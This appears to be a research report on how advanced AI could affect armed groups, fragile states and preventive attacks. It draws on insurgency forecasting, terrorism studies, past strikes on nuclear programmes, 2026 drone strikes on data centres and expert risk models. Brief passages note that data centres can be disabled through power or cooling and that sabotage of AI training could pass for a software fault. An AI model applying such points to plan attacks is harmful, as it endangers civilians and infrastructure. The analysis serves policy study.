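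The closest thing to a test of rebel strength is a comparison between the model by Goldstone and colleagues and an older one by James Fearon and David Laitin, which emphasised conditions that help insurgents, such as rough terrain and large populations. On the same data, the older model correctly identified about 71 per cent of outbreaks, against 82 per cent for the newer one. Goldstone and colleagues based their model on the idea, from earlier studies of revolutions, that most countries have potential rebels with grievances and resources, but a united, competent government can defeat any insurgency. On this view, governments lose when their own elites are divided.

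"Any" is too strong, because no insurgency in their data had a weapon that could kill millions of people. The data therefore cannot show what a united government would do against an insurgency that had one. AI might also destabilise a state by making the warning signs worse. For example, forged evidence of a stolen election could turn a tense partial democracy into a factional one without giving anybody a new weapon. If AI helped to bring down one government, neighbouring states would be at greater risk.

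### Whether weak states produce terrorists or terrorists weaken states

Several studies link terrorism to state weakness. *Incubators of terror* (Piazza 2008) examined 197 countries from 1973 to 2003 and found that chronically failed states were more likely to host groups that commit transnational attacks. The earlier *Draining the Swamp* (Piazza 2007) found a similar pattern in 19 Middle Eastern countries. Campos and Gassebner (2009) used data on more than 130 countries and argued that political instability at home escalates into international terrorism.

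Causation could run in either direction in these correlations. A weak government might let terrorist groups grow, or a long bombing campaign might weaken a strong government. Gaibulloev, Piazza and Sandler (2024), in *Do Failed or Weak States Favor Resident Terrorist Groups' Survival?*, tried to separate the two by looking at natural disasters in combination with ethnic divisions. An earthquake can overwhelm a divided country's government, and terrorist groups can't cause one. If groups survive longer after such shocks, state weakness is probably helping them.

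The study covered more than 600 groups between 1970 and 2016. According to Just Security, groups lasted about 1.7 per cent longer for every 1 per cent of territory the government lost. At that rate, a group would last about a third longer if the government lost a fifth of the country. The method depends on the assumption that disasters help terrorists only by weakening the state. If a group also gains recruits by handing out food after a flood, or steals the relief money, the estimate is too high.

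The same three researchers found in *Are Resident Terrorist Groups Productive in Weak States?* (2025) that groups in weak states also carry out more attacks, at home and across borders, and are much more inclined to kidnap people. These findings held whether the researchers measured weakness by lost territory, poor tax collection, a weak bureaucracy or vulnerability to violence.

Other researchers find a narrower effect. *Does State Failure Cause Terrorism?* (Coggins, 2015) studied 153 countries from 1999 to 2008 and found that most failing and failed states were not especially prone to terrorism. The exceptions were states at war or in political collapse. *State Failure and Transnational Terrorism* (George, 2018) found that failed states suffer more attacks by their own citizens on international targets, but do not send terrorists abroad. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "transnational",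 which covers both a Somali group kidnapping a foreign aid worker in Somalia and a bombing overseas.

Very weak states also have drawbacks for terrorists. Just Security lists poor infrastructure, few prominent targets, hostile rival gangs and a greater risk of foreign intervention. Infrastructure matters even more to a group that wants to use AI, because it needs electricity and usually an internet connection. Logan and Preble, in *Fixing failed states*, point out that Afghanistan was less of a failed state under the Taliban in the 1990s but more of a threat to other countries. Al-Qaeda needed a host that could protect its camps. Strong states can also have a lot of terrorism. According to Hendrix and Young, 54 per cent of recorded attacks between 1970 and 1980 took place in North America and Western Europe.

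Almost all deaths from terrorism now occur in countries affected by conflict. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* counts 5,582 deaths from terrorism in 2025, only 1 per cent of them outside such countries. Conflict is a much broader category than state failure, though. Pakistan, which had the most deaths, has a government with a large army and nuclear weapons. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) counts 65 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Thirteen were wars, which killed at least 1,000 people each in battle that year. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) reports that the 65 conflicts took place in 35 countries and that eight were between states.

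Deaths from terrorism are a poor measure of how well a state is doing, because an armed group that is replacing the state may kill fewer people than one that is only attacking it. In Burkina Faso, deaths from terrorism fell by 45 per cent in 2025. The Institute for Economics & Peace attributes the improvement in the region to jihadists killing fewer civilians, because they had gained territory and now wanted civilians' support. The jihadists were also blockading major cities.

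War, division or bad government usually seems to weaken a state first, then armed groups grow and their attacks weaken it further. Al-Shabaab's advance in Somalia in 2025 fits this pattern. The group came within 50 kilometres of the capital while African Union peacekeeping missions were changing over and the federal government was quarrelling with the regions. It also received weapons from the Houthis. Governments can also drive people to join armed groups. The Institute for Economics & Peace cites research in which 71 per cent of recruits to extremist groups in sub-Saharan Africa said abuse by state security forces finally made them join.

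### Four armed groups that came to govern

Islamic State took Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities, in June 2014 with perhaps 1,500 fighters. On paper, the government had tens of thousands of soldiers and police there, but many had deserted or had never existed. Later that year, Iraq's prime minister said an inquiry had found 50,000 "ghost soldiers" on the army's payroll, whose wages had gone to corrupt officers. Islamic State's commanders included veterans of Saddam Hussein's army, and the group had an income from extortion and oil. It captured many of its heavy weapons from the forces it defeated.

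Technology helped Islamic State most with recruitment. Its online propaganda reached people worldwide, and tens of thousands of foreigners joined. Its bomb-dropping drones became a serious threat only in late 2016 and 2017, when the group was already losing territory. They killed soldiers and slowed the Iraqi advance, but the group still lost Mosul in July 2017.

The Afghan government lost to the Taliban despite having better technology. The United States spent more than $80 billion on Afghan forces, which had aircraft, armoured vehicles and surveillance equipment. The Taliban had mostly rifles, roadside bombs and motorcycles, along with refuge in Pakistan and income from taxing trade and opium. In August 2021, they took Kabul nine days after capturing their first provincial capital. Many garrisons surrendered after negotiations, and some had gone without pay or food. The American government's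 inspector for Afghan reconstruction later judged that the army collapsed mainly because the United States decided to withdraw its troops and contractors, who had kept the aircraft flying. A weak government that rents its AI from a foreign company could lose access to it just as suddenly.

Hezbollah owes the most to technology, but got most of it from Iran, which helped create the group in Lebanon in the early 1980s and has trained and armed it ever since. American officials have estimated Iran's funding at about $700 million a year. In 2006, Hezbollah hit an Israeli warship with an Iranian missile that no militia could have built in a workshop. It also had disciplined fighters and ran schools and hospitals that won it support. It never had to defeat the Lebanese army, which was too weak and divided to disarm it. Its technology also made it vulnerable. In September 2024, Israel detonated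 explosives hidden in thousands of pagers and radios that the group had bought for its members.

Hayat Tahrir al-Sham's victory in Syria is the best evidence that new technology helps armed groups, though drones are unlikely to have caused an entire army to give up. The group built its own attack drones, which helped it break through the Syrian army's lines near Aleppo in November 2024 and probably made that breakthrough faster and less bloody. It took Damascus less than two weeks later. But it had also spent years governing the province of Idlib, where it collected customs duties, absorbed or crushed rival groups and trained its fighters at a military college. Turkish troops had shielded the province from a full government offensive. Assad's soldiers were poorly paid, Russia was busy in Ukraine, and Israel had just badly weakened Hezbollah, which had fought for Assad for years. Most of the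 army fled, and Israel bombed much of what the soldiers left behind.

These four groups are famous because they succeeded. Dozens of others had similar rifles, bombs and drones but never governed a city, which is further evidence that the weapons were not decisive. Islamic State, the Taliban and Hayat Tahrir al-Sham each faced an opponent whose soldiers would not fight. AI could help a group find such an opponent's weak points or persuade its garrisons to surrender. It could also help with governing, since a militia that suddenly has to run courts and collect taxes rarely has enough trained clerks. But it could not provide a refuge across the border or a patron to supply missiles.

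*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* considers whether AI could do at least some of a patron's work. Proxy networks have needed decades of training, equipment and funding, and the paper suggests that AI could shorten that time. It describes this as the least certain part of its argument, because there is no precedent for AI making such cooperation between groups possible.

### Why innovations spread unevenly among armed groups

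Some armed groups don't adopt a method even when it is cheap and effective. The political scientist Michael Horowitz showed this in a 2010 study of suicide bombing, which needs little money or equipment. The main obstacle is organisational, because a group has to recruit people for a mission they can't survive and justify it to its supporters. Horowitz found that groups were less likely to adopt the method if they were older and had established ways of working, and more likely to if they had ties to earlier adopters. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never made it part of their campaigns. Hamas began using it in 1993, soon after Israel deported about 400 of the group's members and allies to southern Lebanon, where they were in contact with Hezbollah.

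Audrey Kurth Cronin, a historian of terrorism and security, puts more weight on the technology itself. In *Power to the People* (2020), she argues that violent groups rarely use the most advanced inventions and prefer ones that are cheap, simple, easy to carry and already on sale. Her main examples are dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle. She expects violent groups to adopt recent technologies that are open to everyone, including drones and AI, in the same way.

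The history of dynamite supports her account of how such tools spread, but it also shows how much states can withstand. From the 1880s, bombers attacked parliaments, theatres and cafés across Europe, and they killed the Russian tsar in 1881. No European government fell as a result. The Russian monarchy lasted until 1917, when it was doing badly in a world war and its soldiers mutinied. The Kalashnikov did more than dynamite to help rebels win territory, but the Soviet Union and China gave away or cheaply sold many of the rifles, so it is hard to tell how much rebels gained from the weapon itself and how much from their patrons' support.

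A downloaded AI model meets most of Cronin's conditions because it is cheap, easy to get and useful for almost anything. Horowitz's findings suggest that many groups will still be slow to use it well. A secretive organisation that bans mobile phones for fear of spies may also be reluctant to describe its plans to software it does not understand. A young group with a few programmers and friends in another movement will probably learn much faster.

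Drones have spread unevenly. Mexican cartels made more than 200 drone attacks in 2022, while the Institute for Economics & Peace counts 77 by Colombian armed groups in 2024 and 2025 combined. The Colombian groups took inspiration from Ukraine. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* argues that people learn in war zones how to use a technology under fire, dodge countermeasures and fit it into existing tactics, and that openly available AI cannot teach them this. If so, contact with experienced fighters will remain valuable even when everyone has the same model.

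### Which states AI would weaken, and which it could help

The historical record suggests that AI would mainly help armed groups where states are already weak, though how far this holds depends on the kind of threat. Based on the figures from the forecasting test, if AI had doubled every country's risk of instability, the decade would have had 21 extra outbreaks, 18 of them in countries already in the riskiest fifth. An AI that helps insurgents recruit, plan and fight would probably raise risk in roughly this way, because it multiplies opportunities that a weak government has already given them.

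If AI had instead added one percentage point to the yearly risk in every country, the riskiest fifth would have had about 2.5 extra outbreaks and all the other countries about 10. A pathogen that any small group could make might have this effect, since it could reach a well-run country as easily as a badly run one. The data from 1955 to 2003 are good evidence against the idea that better-equipped insurgents will bring down functioning states, but they provide almost no evidence about mass-casualty weapons because nothing like such a pathogen appears in them.

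Fragile states could also use AI to become less fragile. The most promising tasks are routine ones, such as checking payrolls, customs declarations and land records. A system that compared soldiers' fingerprints, phone activity and pay records might have exposed many of Iraq's ghost soldiers before 2014. Even simple technology can help. In 2009, a pilot project in Afghanistan began paying some police officers by mobile phone. Several thought they had received a raise, because their superiors had been stealing part of their cash wages. One commander then ordered his men to hand over their phones and PINs.

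Togo's experience is more encouraging. During the Covid-19 pandemic, its government sent money by phone to the poorest people, whom outside researchers helped find by using machine learning on satellite images and phone records. A study by Emily Aiken and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2022, estimated that this method missed fewer poor people than choosing the poorest districts would have. A complete register of households would have worked better, but Togo did not have one.

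Togo's government controls nearly all of its territory but lacked information. Governments in that position have the most to gain from AI. A government whose commanders live off stolen wages will probably ignore an AI system's warnings or switch it off, and one that has lost half the country has no records there to check. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* also warns that governments worn down by a long war may let AI replace officials in intelligence and decision-making when few people are left who could notice its mistakes.

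## Historical cases: attacks on feared weapons programmes

Since the 1940s, governments that feared an enemy's nuclear programme have had to decide whether to attack it. A government that fears what others will do with advanced AI faces much the same choice, so these past decisions are the best evidence of how often governments choose to attack and what they gain by it.

### How often states attack nuclear programmes

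Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They counted an attack as seriously considered if a leader approved it but it never happened, if the government asked another country to help with it, or if leaders or cabinet members argued for it in private.

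They found that states were more likely to attack, or seriously consider attacking, if they had fought the other country before, if that country was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policy interests. The estimated effect of past fighting was 2.8 times its standard error, so chance alone would rarely produce it (p = 0.005). Other researchers later reran the original code on the original data and got the same figure, which confirms the calculation but not that the list of cases is complete.

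Attacks are rare. The same two researchers later counted 16 between 1942 and 2007, about one every four years. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, notes that only a handful took place outside an existing war. During its war with Iran in the 1980s, for example, Iraq repeatedly bombed the unfinished Iranian power plant at Bushehr as part of a wider campaign against economic targets. Countries at war bomb many kinds of targets, so past fighting may predict these attacks partly because it predicts bombing in general.

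Horschig's *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* counts 70 operations between 1940 and 2023, because it includes assassinations, sabotage and cyberattacks. Fifteen of them took place in the early 2020s, more than in all of the 1980s. Better reporting may explain some of this rise. Israel is the suspected attacker in many of the cases, so the total is better evidence of one country's policy than of how governments usually behave.

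Secrecy makes all these counts unreliable. Historians know a lot about American plans to attack China because the United States has declassified many of the documents. Governments that keep their archives closed may have considered and rejected many attacks that are missing from the counts. For events this rare, Bennett's *Historical Case Study* recommends studying close calls as well as attacks.

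### Strikes on Iraq, Syria and Iran

The table compares three strikes with two occasions when a superpower considered attacking and held back.

| Target | Main sites | Retaliation to expect | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | One reactor | Little, as Iraq was fighting Iran | Israel attacked |
| Syria, 2007 | One reactor | Missiles, if Syria felt forced to respond | Israel attacked |
| Iran, 2025 | Several plants, some deep underground | Hundreds of long-range missiles | Israel and the United States attacked |
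| China, 1963–64 | Several plants, poorly understood | A wider war in Asia | The United States held back |
| China, 1969 | Several plants and a small nuclear arsenal | A long land war, perhaps a nuclear one | The Soviet Union held back |

In 1981, Israel bombed Osirak, a reactor France had supplied to Iraq, because Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for several bombs. The intelligence was ambiguous. The reactor was officially for civilian research and international inspectors had access to it, so secretly making enough plutonium would have been difficult. Begin wanted to attack before the reactor started because bombing it later might have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The raid destroyed the reactor and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

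Iraq then began a larger programme and hid it better. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which uses new Iraqi sources, finds that the attack had mixed effects, setting off a secret weapons programme but also pushing Iraq onto a slower technical route, enriching uranium instead of making plutonium. The political scientist Dan Reiter cites an estimate that the number of staff grew from about 400 to 7,000. When the United States bombed Iraq in 1991, it missed some nuclear sites because it did not know about them. Inspectors found and dismantled the programme after Iraq's defeat. The 1981 raid may still have gained Israel some time, since nobody knows how quickly Iraq could have built a bomb with Osirak, but the ruined reactor was poor evidence that the danger was over.

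Israel had better evidence in 2007, because its agents had obtained photographs from inside a reactor that North Korea was helping to build at al-Kibar, in eastern Syria. American intelligence agencies were highly confident that it was a reactor, but had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, partly because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. President George W. Bush turned down Israel's request that America bomb it because he expected "severe blowback". Israel bombed it instead and did not admit this until 2018. Its silence made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, not to retaliate. Syria bulldozed the ruins, and there is no public evidence that it built another reactor. Islamic State seized most of the surrounding province in 2014, and might have captured a working reactor if Israel had not bombed it.

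Iran's programme was much harder to destroy. In June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent used in weapons. Israel argued that Iran was getting too close to a bomb. But American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, had seen no credible sign of a coordinated weapons programme. Israel attacked anyway, and the United States joined nine days later. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people.

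The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's known working enrichment plants, according to The National's *Iran's uranium stockpile probably intact in Isfahan, IAEA's Grossi says* (2026). But the IAEA's chief, Rafael Grossi, thought that slightly more than 200 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent was still in tunnels at Isfahan. If enriched further, Iran's whole stockpile of this uranium would be enough for about ten weapons, so the uranium in the tunnels would be enough for four or five.

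President Donald Trump said the strikes had obliterated the programme. Eight months later, on 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, partly to stop it getting a bomb. Shafaq News' *IAEA lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after US-Israeli strikes* reports that three months of war made no major difference to the IAEA's assessment. The heaviest fighting ended in April, but the two sides were still exchanging strikes in November.

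The attacks also left outsiders knowing much less about the programme. Inspectors had worked in Iran almost every day before June 2025. By November 2026 they could not confirm where any of the 440.9 kilograms was, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. They had also never seen a fourth enrichment plant, near Isfahan. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that Iran refuses to let inspections resume while the United States threatens it. Grossi has warned that the war may convince some of Iran's leaders that they need a bomb.

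Most experts believe Israel is the only nuclear-armed state in the Middle East, so all three strikes protected a regional monopoly. This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. But the United States had a worldwide monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve it.

### Why China's programme escaped attack

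President John F. Kennedy feared that a nuclear-armed China would be much more dangerous. His advisers considered bombing its nuclear plants or sending in saboteurs, and discussed preventive action with officials from Taiwan, according to the National Security Archive (2001). In 1963, Kennedy had an envoy ask the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, whether he would help or at least stand aside, but Khrushchev showed no interest. American military chiefs thought they could destroy the plants they had identified, but expected China to retaliate and the fighting to spread.

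American analysts may not have identified the right plants. They expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, and in August 1964 they thought a test was unlikely before the end of the year. China tested a uranium bomb on 16 October.

A State Department study weakened the case for attacking China's nuclear programme by predicting that a Chinese bomb would change little. According to the study, China would go on probing its neighbours' borders and supporting revolutions, as it already did, and American nuclear forces would deter anything worse. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) reports that the department then largely stopped discussing preventive war. In September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack.

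Restraint did not slow China's programme, and China tested a hydrogen bomb less than three years later. But the study was broadly right about how China would behave. An equally sober forecast of what AGI would change might also prevent a war if leaders believed it.

Soviet leaders had a more immediate reason to attack in 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March. In August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear plants. The American government signalled its opposition. China had an enormous army, and any nuclear weapon that survived the attack could have destroyed a Soviet city. The Soviet Union did not attack and opened talks with China, whose nuclear programme continued. Soviet threats also helped push China towards the United States.

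The Soviet plan may have been a bluff to make China negotiate. A well-known account of the leaders' debate comes from Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, and historians can't check much of it against Soviet records.

Fear of the consequences has helped stop other attacks too. According to Fuhrmann, the heavy toll expected from a war was one reason the United States did not bomb North Korea's nuclear plants in 1994, and India called off an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because it feared foreign condemnation. This is hard to reconcile with Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistical finding that neither fear deters states. Their definition may explain the difference, because they count a government that plans an attack and then cancels it for fear of retaliation the same as one that goes ahead.

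Kreps and Fuhrmann studied 16 attacks and found that peacetime raids delayed programmes modestly, while wartime raids often missed important targets. The most successful attacks came well before the target was close to having a bomb, which suggests that early attacks work best. But at that stage the attacker has the least evidence of a threat and the weakest legal case for using force.

### When the fear was that weapons would reach armed groups

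Attacks meant to keep weapons from non-state groups are a closer parallel to a world of widely available AI. On 7 August 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. Thirteen days later, the United States destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles. The Clinton administration feared that al-Qaeda would get nerve gas there. Its main physical evidence was a soil sample from near the factory that contained a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. The administration also believed that Osama bin Laden had financial links to the site.

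Sudan could not hit back at the United States, so the attack carried little military risk. The missiles killed a night watchman and destroyed one of the country's main sources of medicine. The 9/11 Commission later noted that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment. If the factory made only medicine, the strike had no effect on al-Qaeda's weapons.

RAND's *Striking First* describes how American leaders promised, after the attacks of 11 September, to act earlier against armed groups and the states that might supply them. President Bush justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq partly on the grounds that Saddam Hussein might give chemical, biological or nuclear weapons to terrorists. American intelligence agencies wrongly believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and had restarted its nuclear programme. They also thought Saddam was more likely to help terrorists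 attack the United States if he expected an invasion, so by their own reasoning the attack increased the danger it was meant to remove.

American inspectors later found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. The invasion destroyed the Iraqi state's control of its territory. Looters emptied arms depots, more than 300 tonnes of high explosive disappeared from one site, and insurgents used old munitions in roadside bombs. The war also helped Islamic State's predecessor to grow. In Iraq, a first strike came before state failure and the spread of weapons to armed groups, whereas in the AI forecast it comes after them.

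Events in Syria in December 2024 matched the forecast more closely. Within hours of Assad's fall on 8 December, Israel began bombing Syrian warships, aircraft, missile depots and suspected chemical weapons sites. It reported about 480 strikes in two days and estimated that it had destroyed 70 to 80 per cent of Syria's strategic military capabilities. Its foreign minister said the aim was to keep chemical weapons and long-range rockets from extremists. Israel had watched many of these sites for years, and the defeated army could not defend them. The new government protested but did not retaliate.

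State collapse can therefore lead directly to first strikes. It did here because the weapons were still in known places and nobody could fight back. A collapsing state with nuclear weapons would be a far riskier target. Even after Israel's strikes, it was unclear what had happened to everything Assad left behind. In 2025, the international chemical weapons watchdog estimated that Syria might have more than 100 sites linked to chemical weapons, far more than Assad had ever declared.

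### The disputed example of 1967

The aim in all these cases was to remove a future danger. Preemption, striking because an attack seems imminent, is much rarer. In a 1995 study, Reiter found only three preemptive wars among the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980, including the war Israel began on 5 June 1967.

In May 1967, Egypt expelled UN peacekeepers, moved tens of thousands of troops into the Sinai desert and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel then struck first and destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground within hours. Whether Egypt was about to attack is still disputed. American intelligence doubted it and expected Israel to win whichever side struck first. In 1982, Begin, who had joined Israel's cabinet just before the war, said the troops in Sinai did not prove that Egypt was about to attack. But in 1967 Israel's leaders could not be sure that Egypt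 would hold back. Their country was small, and whichever side bombed first could destroy the other's aircraft before they took off.

During the same crisis, Egypt also had plans to destroy Dimona, Israel's main nuclear facility. Each side therefore had some reason to fear an attack by the other. Historians disagree about how close Egypt was to attacking, even though there were visible troops and public threats. A government expecting an attack by AI-guided hackers would have much less evidence to judge from.

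### Attacks on data centres

Data centres became military targets in two wars in 2026. On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel renewed their war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said the centres were supporting enemy intelligence, according to The News International's *AI data centres become new frontline in modern warfare*.

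The strikes cut power, and water from the fire-suppression systems did further damage. More than six months later, MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) reported that a site in Abu Dhabi and the one in Bahrain were still mostly offline. Amazon could not recover data that customers had stored only at two of the damaged sites. But it said in a September statement, quoted in Mint's *Decoded*, that most customers had restarted elsewhere from backups or surviving copies.

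In October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, one of Russia's two leading AI developers, disrupting email, payments and navigation services. Several parts of a 63-megawatt site in Kaluga went offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. Ukraine then hit a data centre owned by Sberbank, the other leading developer, where Russia plans to open its largest supercomputer in 2027. Cyprus Mail's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia’s biggest data centre* (2026) reports that Sberbank's services continued normally and that neither company has said whether it lost any supercomputers.

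The Sberbank strike may have been preventive, as the headline of CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026) suggests. Hitting a site before its supercomputer starts work would resemble the attack on Osirak. But Ukraine described its strikes as a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres. The Republic of Agora (2025) lists energy disruption and coercion, as well as stopping a weapons programme, among the reasons for attacking nuclear facilities. Similarly, an army may attack a data centre simply because the enemy's banks depend on it.

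All these strikes took place during existing wars, and no government involved said it was trying to stop a rival from reaching AGI. They are therefore weak evidence that countries will start wars over AI, or that mutual assured AI malfunction already operates, but better evidence of how an attack might work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* stresses that data centres are physically vulnerable. An attacker can disable one by knocking out its power or cooling, even if the servers survive.

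The threat of an attack may also slow a project. MSN reports that OpenAI has still not signed a lease at a planned complex in Abu Dhabi, though the report does not establish that the drones are the reason. The complex would use 5 gigawatts, about 80 times as much power as the Kaluga site. Destroying a few commercial data centres would be a much smaller task than disabling every site where a superpower could train a leading model.

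No government is publicly known to have used a cyberattack to ruin a rival's training of an AI model. The closest precedent is Stuxnet, malicious software that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and came to light in 2010. Horschig argues that the attack encouraged Iran to expand its programme. Sabotage of an AI project could stay secret for longer than Stuxnet did, because engineers might mistake it for an ordinary software fault. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried.

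### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Nuclear history is most relevant to a leading AI project that depends on a few very large data centres. An attacker can find them, and destroying them before training finishes might delay the project significantly. The comparison is much weaker once a model has spread.

Enriched uranium is hard to produce and can be measured. Inspectors could report Iran's stockpile to the nearest tenth of a kilogram, and the IAEA tracked a convoy that appeared to be moving some of it shortly before the June 2025 strikes. Each bomb would also use up part of the stockpile. Copying an AI model leaves no comparable physical evidence, and a thousand groups can each have a copy without reducing anyone else's supply. Israel's approach in Syria in 2024, which was to destroy weapons where they were stored, would be unlikely to work against a weapon that doesn't need a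 depot.

AI also has far more civilian uses than most nuclear plants that governments have bombed. Osirak was a research reactor, so destroying it did not stop anyone's wages or cut off a hospital. The chips that run a dangerous AI agent might process bank payments an hour later, so an attacker cannot stop the military use without stopping the civilian use too. This should make attacks more politically damaging for the attacker, but it did not protect Amazon's or Yandex's customers.

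AI changes much faster than nuclear programmes do. Syria spent several years building the reactor at al-Kibar, which gave Israel months to study photographs of it and plan a raid. The two wars with Iran were eight months apart. If a government took that long to discover that its first attack on an AI programme had failed, an open-weight model might already have matched the one it feared. The government would then have much less to gain from attacking again.

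Leaders would also have worse evidence about an AI programme than about a nuclear one. A laboratory can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, but no single measurement shows how dangerous an AI model is. Kimi K3's ranking, for example, depended heavily on the test. The United States was badly wrong about Iraq's weapons even though it was looking for physical objects. Its officials treated Iraq's failure to account for old stocks as a sign that it was hiding them, and a government accused of keeping a dangerous AI model could face the same suspicion.

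## Expert judgement: risk models, forecasts and role-played crises

Armed groups' access to advanced AI has not yet caused a state to collapse or a government to go to war, so researchers have no record from which to calculate how often this would happen. Instead, they ask people who know about parts of the problem, such as virologists, intelligence officers and former ministers. Some researchers split the risk into factors and judge each one. Others collect probability estimates, or give officials an invented crisis and record what they recommend.

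A weather forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on 100 days can check whether it rained on about 70 of them, but nobody can check a forecast of an unprecedented event this way. Expert answers can still show which assumptions a forecast depends on and where well-informed people disagree, but only if the question is precise. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* cites a 2021 United Nations survey of 27 experts, of whom 44 per cent thought the malicious use of AI for terrorism was "very likely" and 56 per cent "somewhat likely". That question was imprecise, because a single AI-generated recruitment poster would have been enough to prove all of them right.

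### A model of how smaller wars could lead to catastrophe

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* is an exercise in structured judgement. Its three researchers think work on AI and war has focused too much on great powers. They examine all other conflicts, including civil wars, proxy wars, fighting with armed groups, and wars between a great power and a weaker country. This category includes Russia's invasion of Ukraine and cartel violence in Mexico, and it covers nearly every war now being fought.

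The researchers ask whether these conflicts are a much smaller source of catastrophic risk than war between great powers, or whether the two are within a factor of ten of each other. They split this into three hypotheses about what such conflicts do as AI improves:

1. They make war between great powers more likely.
2. They increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism.
3. They increase the expected harm from losing control of AI systems.

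For terrorism, they use a standard formula:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

If terrorists made two attempts a year, one attempt in ten succeeded, and each success killed 500 people, the expected harm would be 2 × 0.1 × 500 = 100 deaths a year. The researchers judge how likely each factor is to rise, rather than putting numbers into the formula. They use a scale from British intelligence on which "unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35 per cent, "realistic possibility" 40 to just under 50, "likely" 55 to 75, and "highly likely" 80 to 90. The table gives their judgements for a future with more advanced AI.

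| What changes | More attempts | Higher success rate | Greater severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and weapons spread from war zones | Unlikely | Highly likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI helps people plan attacks | Likely | Likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI helps armed groups work together | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Low |

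War zones mainly affect how often attacks succeed, because people learn to fight there but don't gain a new reason to. An AI model can answer a plotter's follow-up questions as a human mentor would, without giving him an accomplice who might inform on him. The researchers still expect materials, construction and delivery to limit the damage. Bomb-making manuals have been freely available for decades without causing a surge of sophisticated attacks. Groups that depend on local people for recruits and money also have reason to avoid indiscriminate killing.

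The researchers have little confidence in their ratings for cooperation between groups, because alliances that depend on AI have no precedent. They also warn that all their ratings show the direction of a change, not its size. If AI raised attempts, success and severity by 5 per cent each, expected harm would rise by about 16 per cent. If it doubled all three, expected harm would rise eightfold, but the ratings would be the same. All the ratings also assume that armed groups and weaker states get AI capable enough to matter, and the researchers do not forecast when that will happen. The short delay between closed and open-weight models supports this assumption, though small groups may still lack the chips and skills to use these models fully.

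### How a smaller war could draw in great powers

The researchers use two models for this, one of which follows a particular war as it escalates. It multiplies the rate of smaller wars by the chances that great powers join on opposite sides, that this leads towards a direct clash, and that diplomacy fails to prevent one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten such wars begin each year, great powers take opposite sides in 20 per cent of them, 5 per cent of those become dangerous confrontations, and diplomacy fails in 10 per cent of the confrontations. This gives 10 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.01 great-power wars a year, or one a century. A modest fall in diplomacy's success rate, from 90 to 80 per cent, would double the risk to one war every 50 years.

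The other model covers indirect effects. It starts with the rate of crises between great powers and the chance that a crisis leads to war, then multiplies them by a factor for the instability that smaller wars cause. A factor of 1 means smaller wars make no difference.

The strongest evidence against escalation is the Cold War, when the superpowers backed opposite sides in dozens of conflicts without going to war with each other. The researchers attribute this to skilful and sometimes lucky management. Leaders had hours to decide, could talk to each other directly, and could disown or restrain their clients. Leaders needed these safeguards because American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. AI could weaken the safeguards if an autonomous drone hit a great power's troops or a forged video spread during a crisis.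 It could also improve early warning. The researchers judge this kind of escalation "somewhat likely" to raise the risk of great-power war, but accept that the increase may be small. The British scale does not include the term "somewhat likely".

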